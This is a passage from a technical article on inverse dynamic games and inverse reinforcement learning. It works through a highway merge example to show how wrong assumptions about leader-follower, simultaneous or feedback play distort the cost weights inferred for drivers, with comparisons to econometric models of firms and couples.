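|---|---|---|---|---|
| M leads | 2, 4, 4 | Simultaneous moves | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simultaneous moves | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | M leads | 2 | 1 |
| T leads | 4, 2, 4 | M leads | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both minimise the total cost | 4, 4, 2 | Simultaneous moves, each driver self-interested | 2 | 2 |
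| Simultaneous moves | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | Each driver expects the other to hold its speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Getting the roles backwards distorts both weights. When T leads, T drops back only 2 metres because M will do more. An analyst who takes T for the follower infers from this small response to a 4-metre shortfall that $t=0.5$. A follower with that weight would make up a third of whatever M left, so the analyst also thinks that part of M's effort only replaced what T would have done anyway, and raises M's weight to 1.5 to explain why M still did so much. The inferred weights differ by a factor of three, although the drivers are equally careful.

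In the cooperative case, the drivers minimise $a^2+b^2+(m+t)e^2$, so $a=b=(m+t)e$. An analyst who assumes self-interest therefore doubles both weights.

Even an analyst who correctly assumes cooperation learns only the sum $m+t$, since weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would have produced the same merge. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with two simulated players who jointly tilt a beam to control a ball. Their true weights on the ball's position were 20 and 1. When the players minimised their total cost, the estimates were about 10.1 for both, and those weights still reproduced the motion. When the players moved simultaneously and the analysis assumed so, the estimates were 19.7 and 1.03.

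The last row comes from the forecast that the analyst attributes to each driver. M foresaw that T would drop back too. An analyst who assumes that M expected T to hold its speed concludes that M expected a shortfall of $10-3.33=6.67$ metres. Because M gained only 3.33 metres despite that shortfall, the analyst infers a weight of $3.33/6.67=0.5$. The opposite error can be much worse. If each driver expects the other to hold its speed, each moves 5 metres and the shortfall disappears. An analyst who assumes simultaneous moves then has to divide 5 by zero, so no finite weight fits.

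Khakpour and colleagues fitted the simultaneous-move, fixed-prediction and cooperative variants of their intersection model separately, so that differences in accuracy would reflect how each variant coupled the cars. This makes the accuracy comparison fair, but the fitted weights do not mean the same thing across variants. For a merge in which all three distances are 3.33 metres, the simultaneous game gives gap weights of 1 and 1, fixed-speed predictions give 0.5 and 0.5, and joint minimisation determines only that the two weights sum to 1.

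### The general factors

For any true weights, a leading M satisfies

$$\frac{a}{e}=\frac{m}{1+t}$$

An analyst who mistakes a leader for a simultaneous mover therefore infers a weight equal to the leader's true weight divided by $1+t$, where $t$ is the follower's weight. The reverse mistake multiplies the true weight by $1+t$. The follower's condition is $b=te$ under both assumptions, so the analyst still recovers the exact weight of a correctly identified follower.

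The other errors have their own factors. If T leads and the analyst assumes that M does, the inferred weights are

$$\hat t=\frac{t}{1+m},\qquad \hat m=m\,(1+\hat t)$$

If the analyst mistakes cooperation for simultaneous self-interest, the inferred weight is $m+t$ for both drivers. If the drivers move simultaneously but the analyst wrongly assumes that each expected the other to hold speed, the inferred weights are $m/(1+t)$ for M and $t/(1+m)$ for the other driver. M's weight shrinks in this case because the analyst overestimates the shortfall M expected. It shrinks by the same factor when M leads and the analyst assumes simultaneous moves, but there the analyst overestimates how much of the shortfall M's effort could remove.

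The error can be negligible or severe, depending on the follower's weight. If $t=0.1$, treating a leader as a simultaneous mover underestimates the leader's weight by only 9%, because such a follower helps little anyway. If $t=4$, the inferred weight is a fifth of the true value. A driver who leads a very careful follower can leave almost all the work to that follower, and so looks far more careless than a driver with the same preferences who leads a careless follower. The same driver's inferred weight therefore changes with the follower, which can help expose the mistake.

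In all these cases the analyst mistakes a driver's strategic position or expectations for selfishness or caution. A driver may hold back because they expect the other driver to make up the difference, and an analyst who does not know this will see them as selfish. Drivers who do their full share look cautious if the analyst thinks they could have left it to the other driver.

### Firms' costs and a range of answers

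Economists have a similar problem when they infer firms' production costs from prices and quantities. A high price could mean high costs, or weak competition that lets firms charge well above cost. *Identification and Estimation of Firms' Marginal Cost Functions* (Rosen, 2005) expresses the assumption about competition as a single multiplier that measures a firm's markup over cost relative to a monopolist's. The multiplier is zero under perfect competition and one under monopoly. If firms choose quantities simultaneously, it equals the firm's market share.

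The merge also has such a multiplier, $\phi$, which is the amount of shortfall that M expects each extra metre of effort to remove. Then $a/e=\phi m$, with $\phi=1$ for simultaneous moves and $\phi=1/(1+t)$ for a leader. The recording gives only the product $\phi m$, so separating $\phi$ from $m$ requires an assumption about the interaction. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, warn that a wrong assumption about competition can lead to misleading conclusions. They also derive the conditions under which different combinations of competition and costs produce the same market outcomes.

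Rosen allows a range of values for the multiplier and reports all the costs compatible with that range. He illustrates the method with data on a nineteenth-century railway cartel. The precision of the answer depends partly on how much he lets the firms' behaviour vary.

An analyst could treat the merge in the same way. For the recording with 2, 4 and 4 metres, the inferred pair $(m,t)$ is $(0.5,1)$ under simultaneous moves, $(1,1)$ if M led and $(0.5,1.5)$ if T led. The analyst can't say which is right, but under all three assumptions the through driver cares at least as much about the gap as the merging driver does. Allowing for mistaken forecasts would widen the range, because the pair would be $(0.25,0.67)$ if each driver expected the other to hold its speed. Full cooperation could not explain this recording, because both drivers would then have moved equally far.

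### Limits of the example

Real merges take several seconds, and each driver can react along the way. Suppose M and T choose simultaneously in each of two rounds and are penalised for their effort in both rounds and for the shortfall that remains at the end. In feedback play, each moves 1.54 metres in the first round and 2.31 in the second, leaving a shortfall of 2.31 metres. They hold back in the first round because each knows that the other will make up a third of the remaining shortfall in the second. An analyst who assumes open-loop play infers a gap weight of 0.67 from the first round and 1 from the second. The single weight that best satisfies both rounds' optimality conditions, by least squares, is 0.83. Both drivers therefore seem to care somewhat less about the gap than they do, even though neither led.

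Li, Chiu and colleagues find substantial differences between open-loop and feedback paths in other quadratic games too. They warn that open-loop methods may fail to infer the correct costs when players use feedback.

Real drivers also choose when to change lanes. In a simulated merge, Hang and colleagues kept the cost weights fixed and changed only the order of play, which changed how the automated car drove. With weights meant to represent a normal driver, the car waited 0.3 seconds longer as leader than under simultaneous moves, and merged with a gap of 18.9 metres instead of 18.1. With conservative weights, it slowed down and let the other car pass in both games, but its speed at the lane change was 11 metres per second as leader and 17 under simultaneous moves. Leading gave the normal driver a slightly larger gap here but leaves a smaller one in the worked merge, so the direction of the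 bias may not carry over to models with more choices.

Quadratic costs make the follower's response easy to calculate, but other cost functions can lead to a different weight for the leader from the same recording. Suppose that M led and the recording again shows 2, 4 and 4 metres, but T's discomfort grows with the fourth power of the shortfall. A cost of $b^2+e^4/32$ explains T's 4 metres exactly as well as $b^2+e^2$ does. With the fourth power, T gives back three quarters of every extra metre that M gains, instead of half. M's effort then achieves less, so the analyst must infer $m=2$ instead of 1.

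The example also assumes that there is no noise and that the analyst knows exactly what gap the drivers want. If the analyst takes $G$ to be 9.5 metres instead of 10, the apparent shortfall in the same merge is 3.5 metres. With the correct roles and quadratic costs, the inferred weights are $t=1.14$ and $m=1.22$. The error is larger for the leader because the leader's estimate uses the follower's estimated weight.

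Followers may not make best responses either. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* found in its experiment that some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than their own best response, which led first movers to give more than they otherwise would. If T resented M's contribution of only 2 metres and dropped back 3 metres instead of 4, the shortfall would be 5 metres. An analyst who correctly assumed that M led would mistake T's resentment for indifference to the gap and infer $t=0.6$ and $m=0.64$.

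Finally, the two drivers' moves are what economists call strategic substitutes, because T does less when M does more. Moves are strategic complements if doing more makes the other player do more as well. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, show that this difference partly determines whether competing more aggressively in one market helps or hurts a firm strategically in another. Princeton University's *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games* defines the two cases by the sign of the second player's response slope. A firm has a reason to commit to being more aggressive than it otherwise would be if its rival would respond by competing less aggressively, and to being less aggressive if the rival would respond by competing more aggressively.

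Let $s$ be the slope of T's response, meaning how many more metres T drops back for each extra metre that M gains. A leading M then satisfies

$$a=m\,e\,(1+s)$$

In the worked merge, $s=-t/(1+t)$, which is $-0.5$ when $t=1$. An analyst who assumes simultaneous moves infers $m(1+s)$, which is too low when $s$ is negative. If $s$ is positive, the estimate is too high and a leader looks too cautious.

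The slope could be positive if, for example, T disliked doing more or less than M. Adding $4(b-a)^2$ to T's cost gives $s=+0.5$. Under simultaneous moves, both drivers still move 3.33 metres, since equal moves incur no extra cost. But if M leads, it gains 3.85 metres instead of 2, because T will match part of the extra effort. T drops back 3.59 metres, and 2.56 metres remain. An analyst who assumes simultaneous moves infers $m=1.5$. One who also omits the matching term from T's cost infers $t=1.4$, even though T was a follower and made a best response.

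## When data can reveal that the assumption is wrong

In the worked merge, M led and the recording showed 2, 4 and 4 metres. An analyst who assumed simultaneous moves inferred gap weights of 0.5 for M and 1 for T, when both were actually 1. With these wrong weights, the simultaneous game still reproduces the recording exactly, because one merge gives two equations and the analyst has two weights to adjust. This leaves no data to test the assumption.

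More merges between the same two drivers don't reveal that the assumption is wrong, even if the starting shortfall $G$ varies, because with quadratic costs every distance grows in proportion to $G$. If the cars start 20 metres short, the true leader-follower game gives 4, 8 and 8 metres, and so does the simultaneous game with the wrong weights. The analyst could therefore use the wrong game and still predict each new merge exactly.

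Other cost functions break this proportionality, because the strength of T's response then depends on the size of the shortfall. If T's discomfort grows with the fourth power of the shortfall and M's true weight is 2, an analyst who assumes simultaneous moves infers a weight for M of 1.14 when the cars start 4.8 metres short, 0.5 at 10 metres and 0.26 at 21 metres. This drift might alert the analyst that the interaction assumption is wrong. But a simultaneous mover whose discomfort flattens out at large shortfalls would produce exactly the same merges, so an analyst who is free to choose the shape of M's cost function can still explain all the merges while assuming simultaneous moves.

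### A change of partner

Suppose M now leads a merge with a more careful driver, whose gap weight is 3. This driver will make up three quarters of any shortfall M leaves, so M gains only 0.59 metres. An analyst who assumes simultaneous moves divides this by the remaining shortfall of 2.35 metres and infers a weight of 0.25 for M, half the weight inferred from the first merge.

| T's weight | M gains, T drops back, shortfall left (metres) | M's inferred weight, assuming simultaneous moves | M's inferred weight, assuming M leads |
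|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.59, 7.06, 2.35 | 0.25 | 1 |

The wrong weight now gives wrong predictions too. With the weight of 0.5 learned from the first partner, the simultaneous game predicts that M will gain 1.11 metres on the careful driver, nearly twice the true figure. For a driver who never reacts, it predicts a gain of 3.33 metres, but M actually gains 5.

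The analyst can therefore infer M's weight separately for each partner and check which assumption keeps it constant. The check also works if M chose simultaneously. The simultaneous assumption would then give a weight of 1 with both reacting partners, while the assumption that M led would give 2 with the first and 4 with the second. T's weight is the same under both assumptions, so the analyst can tell careful partners from careless ones before deciding whether M led or chose simultaneously.

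Measurement errors make the result less clear. Suppose M led, but the analyst underestimates the desired gap by half a metre. From the partner with weight 1 to the partner with weight 3, M's inferred weight falls from 0.57 to 0.32 under the simultaneous assumption and rises from 1.22 to 1.53 under the correct assumption that M led. Because the inferred weight changes under both assumptions, the analyst has to judge which change is small enough to attribute to measurement error.

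Skalse and Abate cite a similar single-agent result from Cao and colleagues, who showed that combining data from several environments narrows the range of possible rewards. For M, a partner who reacts differently is in effect a different environment.

The test assumes that M has the same preferences with every partner, which may be false. M might care less about the gap in front of a driver who looks attentive. A simultaneous mover with a weight of 0.5 towards the first reacting partner and 0.25 towards the second would produce exactly the merges in the table. Constant preferences seem the simpler explanation, but simplicity is an unreliable guide here. As Skalse and Abate report, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate solutions always exist for an algorithm that learns preferences and a model of behaviour together from one stream of data and favours the simplest combination.

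The test also requires M to know T's weight. Suppose M leads but cannot tell whether T's weight is 1 or 3, and thinks the two equally likely. M then minimises its average cost by gaining 1.35 metres with either partner. When T's weight goes from 1 to 3, M's inferred weight rises from 0.31 to 0.63 under the simultaneous assumption, and from 0.63 to 2.5 under the assumption that M led and knew T's weight. An analyst could wrongly rule out leadership because of this rise, when M did lead but didn't know T's weight. Partners whose differences are visible, such as a loaded lorry and a small car, make a better test, though M may also have different preferences around lorries.

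### Different weights, same path

Even under the right interaction assumption, more than one set of preferences may fit the data. Li, Chiu and colleagues prove this with an example in which two players both push a shared quantity towards zero, such as the difference between two cars' actual and desired spacing. Each player moves twice, reacting to the current difference each time, and effort is penalised twice as heavily for player 2 as for player 1. If both players put a weight of 1 on the difference, it shrinks from 10 to 3.40 and then to 1.36. Weights of 0.5 and 2 produce exactly the same differences, from any starting point. Fixing the overall scale of the weights doesn't remove this ambiguity, because one weight has halved and the other has doubled.

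Each player's moves differ between the two explanations. With equal weights, player 1 removes 4.49 and then 1.36, while player 2 removes 2.11 and then 0.68. With weights of 0.5 and 2, the players swap these moves exactly. Telling the explanations apart therefore requires a sensor that tracks each car, such as a camera, rather than one that logs only the distance between them.

Li, Chiu and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty on large weights to reduce the number of equally good solutions. In their example, the penalty favours the equal weights, which are the true ones, but it would favour them just as much if the true weights were 0.5 and 2.

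### Who went first

The worked merge has one outcome for each pair of weights. When the drivers' only options are to go or to yield, the same weights can have several. Suppose the costs are as follows, with M's cost first:

| | T goes | T yields |
|---|---|---|
| **M goes** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **M yields** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the drivers choose simultaneously, "M goes and T yields" is an equilibrium, since M would lose by waiting and T would lose by driving into M. The reverse is also an equilibrium, for the same reasons. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with a probability of 3/11, so both go about 7% of the time. The costs are the same for both drivers, so they cannot explain who went first. If M leads, the only outcome is that M goes, knowing that T will then yield.

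Suppose M goes first in 70 of 100 recorded merges and T goes first in the rest. One analyst assumes simultaneous moves and concludes that drivers follow some habit or local custom that leads them to the M-first equilibrium 70% of the time. Another assumes leader-follower play and concludes that M leads 70% of the time. Both models fit the data equally well, and neither explains the 70% by the drivers' preferences.

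The assumption also affects what an analyst can learn from a driver who yields. Suppose M waits and T passes. If the drivers chose simultaneously, or if T led, then M preferred waiting to a likely collision, as nearly everyone does. But if M led, T would have yielded had M gone, so M must have preferred waiting to going first. The recording would then be strong evidence that M is patient, and the costs in the table could not be M's.

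Continuous paths have the same problem, since two people walking towards each other can pass on the left or on the right. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot and two people crossing a shared space. The robot was given everyone's cost function but not the equilibrium the people were playing. It computed several equilibria by starting its solver from different initial plans, then updated the probability of each as the people moved. This improved its predictions, and adapting to the most likely equilibrium lowered everyone's costs.

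Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues considered using a strict order of leaders and followers to determine which equilibrium the players follow, but that would require the leaders to announce their plans, which people and robots may struggle to do. They add that earlier leader-follower planners had made the leader undesirably aggressive. They also note that people may have a cultural preference for passing on one side that the cost function omits. An analyst who considers only one equilibrium could reject the right weights just because the drivers passed on the other side.

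### Couples deciding whether to work

Economists encountered multiple equilibria in the 1980s, when they studied how husbands and wives decide whether to take paid work. Standard statistical models of two linked yes-or-no choices gave valid probabilities only if at least one spouse's choice did not affect the other's. Bjorn and Vuong (1984), in *Simultaneous Equations Models for Dummy Endogenous Variables*, removed this restriction by treating the couple's choices as the outcome of a simultaneous game. But some preferences then led to two equilibria, and others to none unless the spouses chose at random. Bjorn (1986), in *Games in Econometrics with Applications to Labor Economics*, handled these cases with extra parameters that divide the probability among the possible outcomes.

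If each spouse is less inclined to work when the other does, the couple's problem resembles the go-or-yield game, in that one of them works and it could be either. In Bjorn's formulas, the extra parameters then affect how often only the husband works and how often only the wife works, but not how often both or neither work. For drivers, the corresponding outcomes are near misses, in which both go, and standoffs, in which both wait. Under a model like this one, those events provide information about drivers' costs regardless of how drivers settle who goes first, but they are rare in ordinary traffic.

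Even with plenty of such events, the frequencies alone would not be enough. Four possible outcomes give only three independent frequencies, while the model has six unknowns for couples with given characteristics: each spouse's basic inclination to work, each one's influence on the other, the correlation between their unobserved reasons, and the division between equilibria. Characteristics that affect only one spouse's payoff can supply the missing information. Bjorn lets the wife's age and education enter only her payoff, and the husband's only his. In a merge, the length of ramp remaining might do this, because it affects the through driver only by changing what the merging driver will do.

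Bjorn and Vuong (1985), in *Econometric Modeling of a Stackelberg Game*, then built a leader-follower version. Apart from ties, it has exactly one outcome for each set of preferences, so it needs no extra parameters. This is convenient, but it isn't evidence that one spouse leads. The usual one-way model, in which one choice affects the other but not the reverse, is the special case where the leader doesn't care what the follower does, which corresponds to an influence term of zero in the merge model.

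A person's role also affects what an analyst can learn about them. In the leader-follower model, Bjorn can estimate separately how the follower's job changes the leader's payoff from working and from staying at home. For the follower, he can estimate only the difference between the corresponding effects of the leader's job. The follower takes the leader's choice as given, so any harm that choice does regardless of the follower's response cancels out when the follower compares options. Likewise, a driver who hates being cut in front of may reveal this when leading, by acting to prevent it, but not when following.

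Bjorn fitted a husband-led and a wife-led model to the same sample of couples. When he assumed that a leader's job offers don't depend on whether the other spouse works, the two fitted almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −1514.93 and −1513.33 (higher is better). But the correlation between the spouses' unobserved reasons for working was −0.45 with the husband as leader and +0.71 with the wife as leader, so their unexplained inclinations to work appeared opposed under one model and shared under the other. The same could happen with two drivers who both slow down, since they could be reacting to each other or to the same patch of ice.

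Neither model is a special case of the other, so Bjorn could not use classical statistical tests to choose between them and instead used a test that Vuong had developed for such comparisons. Such a test can rank the models by fit, but it cannot show that the better-fitting model assigns the roles correctly.

### General results on wrong models of behaviour

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which wrong models of behaviour are harmless for single agents. For a wrong model to be harmless, the true behaviour must match what the model would produce for an equivalent reward. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all possible behaviours the same way or, by a looser standard, if they have the same best behaviour.

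In the merge, mistaking a leader for a simultaneous mover fails this condition, because the inferred weight $m/(1+t)$ represents a different preference from $m$ unless $t=0$. Mistaking a follower for a simultaneous mover causes no error, because both assumptions give the same weight.

According to Skalse and Abate, a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification. A common noisy-choice model is robust to a wrong noise level, and it still identifies the best behaviour as long as the person chooses the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. But this result assumes that the analyst knows how the world responds to each action. An action that is best for a leader who counts on T's braking may not be best in the analyst's model, where T's path is fixed.

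Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about how the surroundings respond to actions, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, and at 0.5 the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. If we count the other driver as part of the surroundings, treating a driver who reacts as a car on a fixed path is a mistake of this kind.

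An action's appeal depends on its average reward across its possible outcomes. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another can leave that average unchanged, so the behaviour stays the same. If the outcomes have different probabilities from those the analyst assumed, the averages no longer match, and two rewards that seemed interchangeable can differ greatly.

This is a worst case over all possible rewards. In the merge, the analyst considers only one unknown weight per driver, and the error shrinks smoothly as T reacts less. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the true reward is among those allowed. A short list of well-chosen cost items therefore offers some protection that a very flexible reward function lacks. Their longer article also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour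 caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

### Good predictions from wrong weights

The wrong weight does no harm when predicting how M behaves with its first partner, provided the predictions also use the simultaneous game. The errors from the wrong weight and the wrong assumption then cancel for every starting shortfall. They stop cancelling when the partner's reactions change, or when an automated car adopts the weight of 0.5 as its own preference.

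An assumption that gives better predictions can even give worse inferences. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied people whose behaviour showed a learner which actions were desirable. Some people simply do the task well, while others choose actions that will teach the learner, and the learner can assume either. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved around a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty. In one condition, participants earned points only for their own moves, and in the other they also earned points if another person learned from watching them.

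The learner did worst when it assumed that people were teaching and they were not. Assuming that people were just doing the task worked at least as well even for people who were trying to teach, although the teaching model predicted their moves better. Milli and Dragan found that the teaching model was the better description for only 70% of them. In simulations where 70% of people taught and the rest just did the task, the learner that assumed teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed. The mixture explained only part of the gap, so the participants must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

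Assuming that someone is teaching resembles assuming that a driver leads, because in both cases the person acts with another's response in mind. But Milli and Dragan's ranking does not establish that simultaneous moves are the safer assumption for drivers, because its proof requires the person and the learner to have the same payoff, and two drivers in a merge have different ones. In the worked merge, mistaking a leader for a simultaneous mover distorts the weight by the same factor as the opposite mistake, so neither assumption is clearly safer.

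Milli and Dragan also give a small numerical example, which translates easily to driving. Suppose that of three patient drivers, two waited and one crept forward, and that of six pushy drivers, two crept forward and four went. Model A gives exactly these frequencies. Model B swaps the two frequencies for pushy drivers, so that two thirds creep and one third go, and therefore predicts the recordings less well. An analyst then sees a driver creep forward and guesses the driver's type, assuming that both types are equally common. Model A gives even odds. Model B gives two-to-one odds that the driver is pushy, which is right, since two of the three drivers who crept were pushy.

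Model B predicts better only because a second error offsets its first. Pushy drivers are twice as common in this sample, and an analyst who knew that would get the right odds from model A. But few analysts can be sure that the rest of their model is correct, so better predictions alone do not show that the inferred preferences have improved.

Predictions test the weights better when they cover partners who react differently from those in the original data. In the merge example, a single recording with the careful driver exposed the wrong assumption that a thousand recordings of the same pair could not, provided that M's preferences had not changed. Models can also fit real traffic data about equally well but differ in how well they predict. An automated car can create informative cases by deliberately varying how it responds.

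## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

Researchers cannot observe how much a real driver cares about a gap, so they cannot use traffic recordings to measure the error in an inferred weight directly. In simulations, they choose the weights and how the simulated drivers take each other into account, compute the drivers' paths and usually add measurement noise. They then infer the weights under a different interaction assumption and measure the error by comparing the result with the weights they chose.

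Some error would remain even under the right assumption, because noise and poor searches also distort the weights. To tell this error apart from the error a wrong assumption causes, researchers need a matched case, in which the simulation and the inference assume the same interaction. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) provides one for open-loop simultaneous moves. Two simulated cars, with five weights each, start opposite their goals and have to avoid each other for 25 seconds. The researchers made 40 noisy recordings at each of 22 noise levels and analysed them with two methods that both correctly assumed open-loop play. One method estimated the paths and the weights together. The other first smoothed each recording and then fitted the weights to it.

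Without noise, both methods recovered the true weights. With noise, the two-step method quickly got worse. For 104 of the 880 recordings, it produced weights so unbalanced that the researchers could not compute the cars' paths from them. That number rose to 218 when they hid the cars' speeds. The joint method never failed this way. An analyst can therefore make the right assumption about how the drivers interact and still infer bad weights.

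Peters and colleagues measured the error in the weights with a cosine error, which depends on the angle between the true and inferred lists of weights and ignores their overall scale. If no weight is negative, it ranges from 0, when the proportions are exactly right, to 1. Large mistakes can produce small values. In the worked merge, inferring a driver's gap weight as 0.5 instead of 1, with the effort weight fixed at 1, gives an error of only 0.05.

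Errors in predicted paths are easier to picture than errors in the inferred weights, but the two can change by very different amounts. In a five-car highway simulation, hiding the cars' speeds barely changed the two-step method's error in the weights but had a large effect on its predictions. Peters and colleagues explain that some weights affect the cars' paths much more than others.

### Feedback drivers and an open-loop analyst

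Li, Chiu and colleagues tested the effect of wrongly assuming open-loop play, using their highway example in which car 1 wants to guide car 2 into a target lane. The simulated drivers chose simultaneously in feedback play. Car 1 had a weight of 8 on car 2's distance from the target lane and zero on its own sideways position. Car 2 had a weight of 4 each on lining up with car 1 and holding a certain speed. The researchers inferred these weights with their own feedback method and with an existing open-loop method.

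The researchers made ten noisy recordings at each of ten noise levels. In the easier setting, the methods had every position, heading and speed at all 40 time steps. In the harder one, the researchers hid the speeds and removed steps 11 to 19, as if something had blocked the view.

They scored both methods by distances between paths and did not report errors in the weights. For each set of inferred weights, they computed the path that feedback play would produce and compared it with the noisy recording and the true path. They then repeated the comparison with the true path from new starting positions. In both settings, the feedback method came closer to the true path and predicted better from the new positions. Its fit to the recordings worsened as the noise grew. The paper shows these differences only as curves.

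The example is very hard for an open-loop analyst because car 1 steers only to influence car 2. Such steering would be pointless in open-loop play, so an open-loop model cannot infer the weight of 8 from the recording. The methods would probably differ less for two drivers who cared more about their own goals than about influencing each other.

Li, Chiu and colleagues also test the open-loop weights strictly, by putting them into the feedback game. This is the right test of whether the weights describe the drivers' preferences, but it may overstate the errors in an open-loop analyst's own forecasts. An analyst who wrongly assumes open-loop play would normally use the same assumption for predictions, so the error in the weights and the error in the assumption could partly cancel, which they cannot do in the feedback game.

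In a second experiment, car 2 also had to avoid a third car. The penalty for getting close to that car was nonconvex, so a search could settle on a poor solution, and it caused numerical problems for the open-loop method. The researchers added a small penalty on large weights. The feedback method again did better, though some of its advantage here may have come from an easier computation.

In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the errors in the weights from an open-loop method and four feedback methods, over 50 trials per scenario. When two simulated agents swapped places, the average cosine error was 0.12 for the open-loop method and between 0.11 and 0.20 for the feedback methods, so the open-loop assumption did no visible harm in that scenario.

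In a five-car ramp merge, the open-loop method had the largest error, 1.38, compared with 0.88 to 1.24 for the other methods. But these figures cannot be correct cosine errors, because the formula cannot exceed 1 when all the weights are positive. At most they rank the methods, and the ranking does not isolate the effect of the interaction assumption. When four agents swapped places, the open-loop method had an error of 1.22, while a feedback method had an error of 3.13 after the researchers replaced the neural network that estimated its weights with a simpler search. In that comparison, the method of searching for the weights mattered more than whether the model allowed for reactions.

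### Signals and noisy replies

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, found a similar pattern with drivers who can only go or wait. They compared two models of how these drivers coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, each driver privately receives a recommended action, as if from a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying. In the other model, each driver acts without such recommendations, repeatedly making a noisy best response to the other's last action.

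The researchers first generated decisions from a correlated equilibrium with known weights, then inferred the weights with three methods. Two of the methods correctly assumed a correlated equilibrium. One of these is new and finds the weights that make the observed decisions most probable. The other is older and only requires the observed frequencies to be roughly consistent with equilibrium. The third method wrongly assumed noisy best responses. The table gives the average absolute error per weight.

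| Game and number of decisions | Correlated equilibrium, new method | Correlated equilibrium, older method | Noisy best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract game, 500 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| Abstract game, 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.433 |
| Abstract game, 2,000 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| Traffic game, 500 | 0.019 | 0.111 | 0.041 |
| Traffic game, 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| Traffic game, 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.043 |

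In the traffic game, the wrong assumption gave more than twice the error of the best method, but a smaller error than the older method, which made the right assumption. The older method's error was 0.111. Setting all sixteen weights to zero would be barely worse, with an error of 0.125, because most of the true weights are zero or close to it.

The abstract game has only four weights, between 0.3 and 0.7, and an analyst who set them all to 0.5 would be off by 0.15 on average. With 500 decisions, even the best method did little better. With 1,000 decisions, the noisy-response method's error jumped to 0.433. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues link this jump to a sharp rise in their estimate of how reliably the drivers chose the better action. In that model, only the product of reliability and the weights affects behaviour, so part of the error may be in the weights' overall scale rather than their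 relative sizes.

In another test, simulated drivers received signals. The new method predicted 86.4% of their decisions correctly and the older one 41.8%, although both assumed a correlated equilibrium. The researchers also ran the traffic simulator without signals and report that the two correlated-equilibrium methods no longer matched the behaviour well, while the noisy-response model predicted 72.6% of decisions. They give no errors in the weights for this case. The experiments therefore measure the error from assuming noisy responses when drivers follow signals, but not the error from assuming a correlated equilibrium when there are no signals.

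### Drivers who are still learning about each other

The games so far assume that drivers know each other's weights. Strangers on a road don't, and may have to infer them while driving. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, Soltanian and Zhang (2026) study two agents that are both learning about each other. Earlier methods usually have one agent learn about the other while assuming that the other agent already knows everything about the first. An agent that assumes this misinterprets any action that resulted from the other's ignorance.

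The worked merge shows which way the misreading goes. Suppose M and T choose simultaneously and their true gap weights are $m$ and $t$, but T believes that M's weight is $\hat m$. T then drops back $tG/(1+\hat m+t)$ metres. If M assumes that T knows the true $m$, M infers

$$\hat t=t\,\frac{1+m}{1+\hat m}$$

If both true weights are 1 and T thinks M's is 3, T expects M to make most of the adjustment and drops back only 2 metres. M concludes that T's weight is 0.5. If T thinks M does not care about the gap, T drops back 5 metres and M infers a weight of 2. Overestimating the other driver's caution therefore makes a driver look less cautious than they are, and underestimating it has the opposite effect.

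The direction of the bias is different in games where one driver does more when the other does more. In Soltanian and Zhang's equations, the error in one agent's estimate contains a term proportional to the other agent's error. The sign and size of that term depend on how each agent's actions respond to its beliefs, so the bias has no fixed direction.

The error may also fade over repeated merges. If M and T both start by believing that the other's weight is 3, and each revises that belief completely after every merge, their estimates go to 0.5, 1.33, 0.86 and 1.08, and eventually settle at the true value of 1. Drivers who meet only once don't have time to correct their estimates this way. Soltanian and Zhang also prove, for games in which each agent's action depends linearly on its own unknown preference, that ignoring the other's learning can prevent the estimates from settling, no matter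 how fast or slowly the agents learn. With their method, which tracks what the other agent has learned so far, the estimates do settle if the agents learn slowly enough.

The method was tested in 300 simulated crossings of an intersection, with the weight each car placed on avoiding the other drawn at random from between 20 and 50. The cars never collided when they knew each other's weights. They collided 13 times when each assumed that the other knew its weight, and 4 times when each allowed for the other still learning it. The cars took about 1.6 seconds to cross in both of the latter cases, so the safer method did not simply make them wait.

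In another version, each car also incurred a penalty for leaving the other with a wrong estimate of its weight, which gave it a reason to drive in a way that revealed the weight. The estimation errors fell as this penalty increased, and at the two highest settings the cars never collided. They used about 12% more control effort than without the penalty.

The method requires knowing how the other driver learns and what that driver believed at the start. In a simulated lane merge, the true weights were 5 and 80, but each car initially estimated the other's weight at 100. The method still recovered the true weights in all 50 runs in which each car's guess about the other's starting estimate was wrong by up to 70%. With larger errors, it began to diverge. All the agents were simulated, including a "human" pilot in a separate landing task, so the experiments do not establish that real drivers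 learn this way.

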